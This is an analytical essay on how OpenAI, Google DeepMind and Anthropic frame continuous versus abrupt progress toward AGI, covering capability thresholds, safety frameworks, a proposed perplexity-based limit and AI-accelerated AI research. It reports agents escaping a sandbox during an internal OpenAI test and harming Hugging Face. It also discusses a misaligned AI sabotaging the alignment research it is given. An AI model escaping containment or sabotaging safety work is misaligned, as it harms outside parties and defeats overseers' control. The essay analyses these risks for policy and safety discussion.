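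Kahn found a circular argument in the essay. Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that they were needed to defend against other dangerous AI. Yet he also wanted a slowdown. The two positions can be compatible if companies slow down together, because each would then need less defence. But a company that slows down alone may have to defend against systems stronger than its own, so every company has a reason to let the others go first. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, described the problem in a statement that Shivam says more than 1,100 AI researchers signed in July: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

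### The incident as a test

The attack on Hugging Face supports part of the argument that gradual progress lets people learn. Barak had predicted that a series of accidents would happen well before any AI could kill everyone. This one was conspicuous, and people could recover from it. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models in response, and Brockman said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

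It also showed a weakness in the policy of iterative deployment, which treats release as the step that exposes the world to a system, because the agents harmed an outside company during an internal test. Holding a model back from customers does not remove the risk if the model can escape on its own, so a developer needs strong safeguards before testing begins.

OpenAI had already announced restricted access to its cyber models in February because, Brockman said, it "saw this wave coming". The interviewer at Stratechery asked why, in that case, it had not used its models to check whether its own sandbox was secure. Brockman replied that the test had been running inside a sandbox and that OpenAI had begun building a much more secure one early in the year. He conceded that the company could perhaps have started its security drive a couple of months sooner, but said the weaker models available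 then would have made much less progress. He said cyber models had gone from "not that useful" to "incredibly capable" within months.

His explanation may well be accurate, but it undermines the assumption that developers will see a danger coming and prepare for it, because OpenAI saw this one coming and was still too late. The skill may have improved in small steps, but it became useful to defenders at about the same time it became dangerous, which left little time to act on the warning.

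Astra's safety rating is another example of a sharp threshold applied to what may be gradual progress. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated as a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. A model's ability to break into computers can improve a little with each version, but OpenAI applies different rules once a model crosses the threshold. Although OpenAI had long since stopped expecting to identify the first AGI, it was prepared to identify the first model with a given dangerous ability. A threshold of this kind is probably more useful, since people know what to do when a model crosses it.

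By mid-September Altman was saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI later said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month for safety and security work, at a "real competitive cost". A pause like this is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because it sets the company back, though OpenAI has not given outsiders a way to check by how much. The pause came after an embarrassing public failure, so it does not show whether OpenAI would stop before one happened.

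### Limits on a smooth scale

OpenAI's leaders became more specific about stopping points in the last months of 2026. In October, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI systems. That firm would have to pull so far ahead that it could disable all its rivals, the outcome Hanson had argued against in 2008.

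On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed a common measure of progress on which developers could base safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in text it has not seen, so a lower score is better. OpenAI reports its logarithm. On the company's main test, which uses OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The Vanguard USA quotes Pachocki as saying that "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models, and Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

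If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that began solving open problems. Over that ten-point rise, the models went from writing passable essays to doing original mathematics. Better prediction was not the only cause, since Pachocki acknowledged that training models to reason makes them more capable without lowering their perplexity. Still, he was now describing a scale on which capability improves by degrees and important abilities appear in particular ranges of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

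OpenAI's data also don't look much like one smooth curve. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, so most of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other later stages of training. Scores improved greatly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI admits it had little test data. If the shape is real, the steady progress users saw was the sum of several uneven kinds of progress, much as Brockman had described.

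Pachocki wanted developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he thought there was little time, because AI could help drive fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and these might outpace work on safety. But he did not set a first limit or a date. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objected that scores from different laboratories cannot be compared directly, and researchers at Google DeepMind said that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

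Altman and Brockman took up the proposal eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes its two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can rise as confidence in safety grows. The second is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of the future.

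Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point about the first principle. The limit has no number, and the people who set it can raise it whenever they feel more confident, so it would not stop any existing model. The second principle could stop one if somebody other than the developer decided whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had at least stopped suggesting that gradual progress through repeated releases would ensure safety.

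The day after the essay appeared, Altman spoke at a conference held by Amazon Web Services, which sells OpenAI's models to businesses. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he said progress had accelerated sharply in 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027. He also said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. At the conference he described the acceleration as a "new renaissance", whereas in the essay he had described it as a reason for limits. The two positions are compatible, since OpenAI had also said in the essay that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

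Altman had also come to see gradual change as a danger. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and Brockman both firmly rejected letting AI take control gradually, and that he thought it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four. In 2023 OpenAI had favoured a gradual transition because it would give people time to understand what was happening and respond. But people respond only to changes they notice, and Altman had predicted that every wonder would soon seem routine. If the same happens with each decision people hand to an AI, they could give up control of the future without objecting to any one step.

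## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and its assumption of approximate continuity

Researchers at Google DeepMind already had a graded scale of AGI three years before Pachocki proposed a common measure of progress in November 2026. In April 2025 the company also explained what it did and did not mean by continuous progress. Either could be a change of mind, depending on what the company's founders had said before.

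Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese report on an interview Hassabis gave to the *Wall Street Journal*, he planned from the first day to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Read literally, the plan requires finishing the first step before starting the second, but DeepMind did not wait. AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won the field's main competition in 2018 and 2020, although it could do nothing else and was plainly not AGI.

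Legg came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for the title of a book, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 article on military technology. He described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Agents can have more or less of this ability, and the definition doesn't set a level that counts as AGI.

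A system could meet either Legg's description of AGI or OpenAI's Charter definition by small steps. DeepMind therefore seems to have had less to change its mind about than OpenAI did. The evidence for this is thin, though, because someone can define AGI without forecasting how the last few years before it will go.

### Six levels

In November 2023 Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known by its subtitle, "Levels of AGI", proposed grading AI systems much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Legg was one of the eight authors. They examined nine existing definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's Charter, and drew six principles from them:

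1. Judge what a system can do, and ignore how it does it. Consciousness is therefore not required.
2. Consider both how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them.
3. Require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
4. Count what the system is able to do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
5. Test it on tasks that people value in real life.
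6. Describe a path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The fourth principle was partly a criticism of OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues thought this implied that a system must be deployed before it counts as AGI, and laws or customs might prevent a capable system from earning anything.

The grid has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

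| Level | Cut-off | Example of a narrow system | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People working through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
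| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's cut-off on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at mathematics and at getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues placed them at Level 1.

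The grid clearly shows what people disagree about. Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are already AGI corresponds to Level 1. Morris and colleagues matched Legg's description to Level 2 and OpenAI's Charter to Level 4. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that Altman told an interviewer in 2024 that the two of them would probably not agree on the month or even the year when AGI arrived. They could use the grid to check whether they meant the same thing by AGI.

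### Lines on the scale

 

Unlike OpenAI's five levels, Google DeepMind's measure the same tasks throughout, so a system can move up the scale gradually, but the cut-offs are still sharp. On a test of 100 cognitive tasks, a system that matches the median skilled adult on 50 would be Emerging, and one that does so on 51 would be Competent. Morris and colleagues considered this boundary important, writing that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved".

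A system that improves steadily would also reach the levels at uneven intervals. Suppose people's skill at a task follows a bell curve and a system improves by a tenth of a standard deviation each month. The system would take about 13 months to go from Competent to Expert and another 10 or 11 to reach Virtuoso. It would then take about nine months to become Superhuman in a field with a thousand practitioners, but about two years in a field with a million, because the best of a million people would be further above the average.

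*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions, credits the levels with making it harder to shift the standard for AGI, since they set more than one threshold. But it finds that the percentiles need to be specified further and that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. Those decisions remain linked to the laboratory whose models are being graded. It adds that this is not evidence of a strategic motive behind the "Emerging" label.

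According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel had a different complaint, that the levels grade performance finely but treat generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed five degrees of generality instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had already put a "broad" column between narrow and general. The objection seems right, because a system that could handle law, medicine and software but little else might still change the world, yet it would fit neither of the original columns.

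### Ten faculties

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a more detailed way to measure generality. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them.

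Burnell and colleagues proposed giving AI systems and people the same tasks under the same conditions. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and an independent party would check private test questions that the systems had not seen. For each faculty, researchers would then work out what percentage of the people a system outperforms, producing a profile of ten scores. They thought existing tests were inadequate for this, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

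A profile shows gradual progress better than a single level does, but it also shows how AGI could arrive abruptly. Burnell and colleagues wrote that a system lagging behind people in even one faculty would not match the generality of human intelligence. Many current systems, for example, learn only during training or within one conversation. If a system were at the 99th percentile in nine faculties but the 30th in learning, a single new method that fixed learning could turn it from an obvious failure into a candidate for AGI. Burnell and colleagues described intelligence as continuous, but they also said that creating a system with all of people's cognitive capabilities "would mark a historic moment".

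### What approximate continuity means

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) described how Google DeepMind hoped to prevent AI from causing severe harm to humanity. They had in mind a Level 4 system, which they renamed "Exceptional AGI", and thought it plausible that someone would build one by 2030.

One of Google DeepMind's five background assumptions is "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The company explicitly makes no assumption about how fast capabilities will improve in calendar time. It claims only one of the four things "continuous" can mean, that capability rises smoothly with inputs.

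The assumption allows for sudden improvements if they do not take a model from completely incapable to reliable at a task in one step, are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and are confined to narrow skills. Google DeepMind expected the model's other weaknesses to limit what anyone could do with a new narrow skill.

Shah and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence for approximate continuity. The first was that in well-funded research, thousands of people divide a large goal into many smaller problems, so a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. Even where contributions simply add up, if one of a hundred equal lines of research suddenly went ten times as fast, total progress would rise by only 9%. Katja Grace and colleagues had searched the history of technology for leaps and found several worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Given how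 widely they had searched, Grace judged such a leap in AI relatively unlikely.

Broad test scores have also been fairly predictable. Gadre and colleagues forecast a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power used to train the model. Owen's forecasts of aggregate scores across a tenfold increase in computing power were off by up to 20 percentage points. That is a large error for anyone planning safeguards, because a model forecast to succeed half the time could actually succeed 70% of the time.

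On individual tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model had gone from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen because it was awkward for language models. Both steps involved roughly ten times as much computing power. This offers limited reassurance because, by the paper's own figures, the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold in 20 months.

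Some other apparent jumps come from the way researchers score a task, as in the earlier example of a job with ten steps. Shah and colleagues cited this explanation but were careful not to rely on it heavily. People usually care about the abrupt measure, such as whether a program works, and researchers may think of a smoother one only after seeing the jump.

In the last and least convincing part of their case, they looked for reasons why future AI might differ from past technology. The best reason they found was that many abilities might appear together once a model's reasoning became coherent enough. They replied that other technologies also have thresholds, yet rarely advance in leaps.

 

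The argument from bottlenecks works only while a system has several of them. If it is weak in only one faculty, a leap in that faculty could improve nearly everything it does.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the evidence for approximate continuity was "relatively robust", while advising caution because no theory rules out jumps.

### What the safety plan takes from it

Assuming approximate continuity allowed Google DeepMind to postpone some problems. Shah and colleagues planned for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale. They left research on superintelligence and on systems that edit their own weights for later, because they expected to see such abilities coming. They could also test their safety methods on existing models and correct whatever failed. They valued iterative deployment because a company's users may discover abilities that its staff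 have missed.

OpenAI had used a similar premise a month earlier to argue that deployment aids safety. Shah and colleagues were more cautious. They thought that releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear was right for most risks but insufficient for severe ones, because the harm would be too great to wait for. They cited the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis.

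The company applies this caution through capability thresholds. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, researchers work out how someone could use a model to do serious harm and what level of ability that would take. They turn that level into a score on a set of tests and forecast when models will reach it. If a model scores below the threshold, the company can argue that it is incapable of the harm. If it scores above, the company adds safeguards and has people try to break them. The forecasts depend on continuous progress, because a threshold gives little warning if models' abilities can suddenly jump past it.

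Like OpenAI's, these thresholds concern particular dangers, so they can be applied without deciding whether a model is AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for this approach. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Because abilities arrive so unevenly, the paper argues, there is no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, and policy should depend on models' skill at cyberattacks, virology and autonomous AI research.

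If the assumption failed and AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, Shah and colleagues thought they would very probably have missed some major problem. Less predictable progress would require wider safety margins and more emergency work, and at the extreme, protecting against every possible increase in capability would become economically infeasible. If a new approach to building AI replaced the present one, they would have to fundamentally reconsider their plan. Developers could also respond to unpredictable progress by slowing down, which would be expensive mainly for them.

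They also described how the assumption could fail without a new model. Somebody outside the company might make an existing model much more capable by finding a better way to prompt it or connect it to tools. Users everywhere would suddenly have access to capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

### Smooth against inputs, sudden in time

Shah and colleagues thought that AI might greatly accelerate its own development. They used a model from economics in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, *c*. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software, then

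*dA/dt = θc*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>γ</sup>, where *γ* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

Here *θ* is a constant, *λ* measures how much additional research effort helps, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *λ* is greater than *β*, the exponent *γ* is above 1, which gives the same kind of accelerating loop as in the earlier illustration of Altman's "Gentle Singularity". Here, though, researchers have tried to estimate the quantities that the exponent depends on.

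The estimates are inconclusive. For computer chess, where the data are best, Erdil and colleagues put the ratio of *λ* to *β* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This suggests that the loop slows down, though 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. In four other areas of software, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model overstates growth by leaving out experiments that need a lot of computing power, and understates it by holding the supply of chips fixed.

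Once AI can do expert-level AI research, Shah and colleagues saw "a significant chance" of a large jump in capabilities with respect to time. The continuity assumption would still hold, because it concerns progress relative to inputs, and automated research is one of those inputs. They answered Yudkowsky the same way, agreeing that self-improvement could speed up progress drastically but denying that it would produce jumps relative to the effort going in.

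The distinction between progress relative to research effort and progress over calendar time is coherent, but it makes the assumption hard to refute and less useful to others, such as governments. If AI did ten years of research in three months, capabilities could stay exactly on trend relative to research effort, but a government would have only three months to respond.

Shah and colleagues answered that AI must speed up safety research as well. If safety researchers also did ten years of work in those three months, they would have as much chance to prepare as before. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned AI could sabotage the research it does, and that only an aligned model can be expected to try its best when aligning its successor. Their answer therefore works only if developers have already aligned the systems that do the research. It also does little for courts, schools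 and legislatures, which cannot fit ten years of adapting into three months.

### The foothills of the singularity

Hassabis closed the keynote at Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated the line, and that by the singularity he meant "the era that we're in". Altman had already described the singularity as unfolding over years, and Brockman described AGI the same way that September.

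The image suits the paper because foothills rise into mountains without a break, though the ground ahead is steeper. At Stanford in June, according to Stanford GSB (2026), Hassabis said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, which would mean a hundred times as much change per year. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, AGI's equivalent would take about a decade, close to the "10- or 15-year shakeout" in the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*.

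Hassabis still spoke of AGI as something that arrives. In May he said it could come in four years or sooner and called AI agents a "practice run" for it, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him on the "precious window before AGI arrives".

His policy proposal did not depend on identifying that arrival. In a July essay he called for an American standards body, overseen by the government and funded largely by industry, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Developers would at first voluntarily submit "Frontier-class" models, those above certain capability thresholds, for review up to 30 days before release. The body would update its tests every quarter. That schedule could keep up with steady progress, but perhaps not with the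 acceleration that Shah and colleagues considered plausible.

程 reports that by October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. He had long said five to ten years, and at the start of 2026 he said three to five. Part of the latest change is due to the passing of time. His January forecast meant 2029 to 2031 and his October forecast meant late 2028 to late 2029, so the range moved earlier by a few months at one end and more than a year at the other.

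Hassabis had also set a demanding test for AGI. Developers would give an AI only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and see whether it could work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. The test sets a single pass-or-fail threshold that almost no human could meet. Passing it would put a system near the top of Google DeepMind's scale, whereas Legg's description of AGI matches Level 2. If Hassabis is right that a system able to pass his test is two or three years away, AGI in Legg's sense should arrive sooner.

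## Anthropic's smooth exponential and its preference for "powerful AI"

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and several of them had already spent years studying the patterns that make AI progress look smooth. Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023, twelve days after Altman described the first AGI as a point on a continuum. In it, the company wrote that some of its founders had noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter. In 2019 they worked out scaling laws, which showed that developers could predictably improve AI by making models bigger and training them on more data. Partly because of those results, they then led the effort to train GPT-3.

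Anthropic probably believed from the start that capability rises smoothly with inputs. Companies tend to overstate their own foresight, but several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and training it would have made little sense to anyone who didn't expect scale to help.

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, signed OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, as did Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later founded Anthropic with him. OpenAI later said it had been cautious with GPT-2 because it viewed AGI as a sudden jump, but some of the people who signed the announcement were working out scaling laws that same year.

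They were cautious again at Anthropic. The company trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began to release Claude only when the best public systems had nearly caught up, because it did not want to speed up the field. Anthropic held Claude back even though it believed progress was continuous, whereas OpenAI argued in 2025 that deployment helps safety if progress is continuous.

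### Predictable on average

Of the four things that "continuous" can mean, Anthropic claimed only smoothness in 2023. It wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries but had to prepare for the one it anticipated, in which AI could reach human level at most intellectual tasks within a decade. It said that using AI in AI research could make the change "especially swift". It thought rapid progress would disrupt employment and the balance of power between nations, so it did not expect society to feel the effects gradually.

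Anthropic said that in 2019 its founders had thought progress might stop at any of several "walls", including logical reasoning, long-term memory and handling images as well as text. By 2023 AI had got past some of them, so most of the founders had become more convinced that rapid progress would continue.

Anthropic made an exception to its claim of smoothness, writing that large models differ in kind from small ones, "including sudden, unpredictable changes". Such changes are compatible with scaling laws. Suppose researchers test a model on 100 tasks, and each week it goes overnight from failing one of them to doing it perfectly. Its average score rises steadily by one point a week, but anyone who cares about a single task, such as designing a pathogen, sees no progress for months and then a jump. Anthropic hoped to get some warning of these jumps by training bad traits, such as deception,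 into small, harmless models and measuring how the traits changed with size.

Amodei has since described the overall trend more boldly, writing in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that behind the public's changes of mood was a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities. In his notes on the essay, Glenn Lockwood objected that scaling is jagged close up and smooth only from a distance. He compared Amodei's reading to the way people have reinterpreted Moore's Law, the old forecast about computer chips, to keep it alive. The danger is real, because someone who treats every stall as noise will never see the trend fail. But an average can be informative even when its parts are jagged, if people decide beforehand what goes into it.

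Anthropic was much less willing to assume that danger would also grow smoothly. In 2023 it set out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot". Yudkowsky and Soares made much the same point against AI companies two years later.

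The company nevertheless concluded that safety researchers needed to work on the most advanced models. Some serious problems might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself according to written principles. And if large models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers would need those models to prove it.

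Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found this unpersuasive. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the document, he complained that it did not discuss incentives, although Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also asked whether other laboratories would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic had admitted that its work on AI might bias its forecasts and that safety research could accelerate dangerous technology, but such admissions do little to restrain a company under that pressure. Anthropic said it was planning commitments that outsiders could check, under which it would develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if they met safety standards.

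### Steps on a slope

Anthropic published the first version of these commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Amodei presented it at the AI Safety Summit that November. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Each level sets the safeguards required for models with a given degree of dangerous ability. If each new model gives a would-be bioterrorist slightly more help than the last, Anthropic's obligations stay the same until that help reaches the next threshold, when Anthropic must meet a higher standard of protection against theft and misuse.

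Like Google DeepMind's thresholds, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels give useful warning only if progress is fairly smooth. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to test for the next level each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold. This would detect gradual gains but not a sudden jump between two tests.

The original policy also committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 had dropped this pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published risk reports and plans for improving safety. Whether Anthropic pauses at a threshold therefore depends on its rivals as well as on the model. Two equally advanced companies could each cite the other as a reason to continue past a point that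 both consider dangerous. Amodei defends staying in the race by arguing that if careful companies stop, they may leave AI to authoritarian powers. That is a serious argument, but it is strongest when the race is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners on safety.

### A country of geniuses

Anthropic has thresholds for particular dangers, but Amodei prefers not to use the best-known name for a general one. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei* quotes, he called AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He preferred "powerful AI", by which he meant a model with these properties:

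1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
2. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, from a keyboard to the internet, with more skill than the most capable people.
3. It can work alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
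5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work separately or together.

Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The description is much more specific, and more demanding, than the Charter's "most economically valuable work". But he gave no test for it, and most of the properties come in degrees, so it is still unclear when a system would count as "powerful AI". For example, a model might surpass every Nobel laureate in chemistry but lose track of any job that lasts longer than a day.

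In the January essay, Amodei asked readers to imagine a literal country of geniuses materializing in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants would all be more capable than any Nobel laureate, and it would take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else could take. He presented this as a thought experiment for a national security adviser and said the analogy was imperfect. Still, the image seems to suggest that powerful AI would arrive at a single moment, which a smooth exponential was supposed to rule out.

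Both images could be accurate because a trained model can be copied. Suppose one model can do nine-tenths of a research project before it gets stuck, and its successor can finish. That improvement is modest enough to fit a smooth rise in capability. But once training ends, the company can use the training chips to run copies of the new model, and within weeks it could go from having no independent AI researchers to having millions.

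The image of a country of geniuses in a datacentre also leaves out the systems that came before it. If progress is smooth, the same chips would have been running millions of slightly less brilliant workers six months earlier, and the security adviser should already have been alarmed. Amodei came closer to this in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, when he wrote of AI becoming "the full country of geniuses", which implies that there could be a partial one. The metaphor does bring back a threshold, mainly to help people picture the end of a process they might otherwise not notice. Quartz counted twelve uses of the metaphor in the January essay, which the reporter thought also read as a "positioning statement".

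A threshold also allows Amodei to give dates. In October 2024 he thought powerful AI might be as little as one or two years away. In January 2026 he gave the same range but said it could be much further off. That June he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued for only another year or two. He had grown more confident, but his earliest date had moved later almost as fast as time passed. The first two statements were about what was possible, so he has not been proved wrong, but forecasts of this kind are hard to test.

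Amodei does not think his view of the trend has changed. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about his biggest update in three years, he replied that the exponential had gone "about as I expected it to go". thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, likewise found Amodei's January essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier work.

Amodei now draws a different policy conclusion from the smooth exponential. Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety tests, because it thought stricter rules written in advance might miss the real risks. In June Amodei called for compulsory testing by outsiders and for government power to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aeroplanes. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses. He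 uses the smooth curve to argue that a government that waits for dramatic effects will be too late, while Altman has used one to suggest that life will feel manageable.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also from June 2026, gave evidence that the loop Good had imagined was beginning. Anthropic said that AI was already doing much of the work of developing AI, but that it could not yet design and develop its own successor and that this outcome was not inevitable.

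| What Anthropic measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months before) | 76% (May 2026) |
| How much Claude sped up a small training program | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
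| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher who went astray | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make that training program run four times as fast. In another experiment, AI agents worked on how to get a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, whereas two researchers had closed about 23% in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

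Anthropic acknowledged that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also disclosed that a copy of Claude judged both the coding sessions and the choice of next steps, and that the researchers' choices came only from moments when they were known to have taken a detour. The company thought people were still better at choosing which problems to work on. But it argued that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could greatly speed up progress without having a brilliant idea. This continuous view of research makes self-improvement look easier, because a machine only needs to be good at small steps.

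Anthropic also wrote that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months, down from every seven months previously. Its own examples don't illustrate this speedup very well. They run from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, so the length doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the speedup from the older rate must have come before most of this period. Anthropic acknowledged that its exponentials might turn out to be S-curves, which flatten, but thought this unlikely because it had not yet seen any flattening.

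Some outsiders were unimpressed. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who thought the big companies were all joining a self-improvement "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa expected AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster, but saw no game changer. The magazine noted that sceptics can see such announcements as a business strategy in which Anthropic draws regulators' attention to the frontier while continuing to race towards it.

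Anthropic was also uncertain about the size of the speed-up. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, did not go as far as claiming that AI had doubled the company's rate of progress. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

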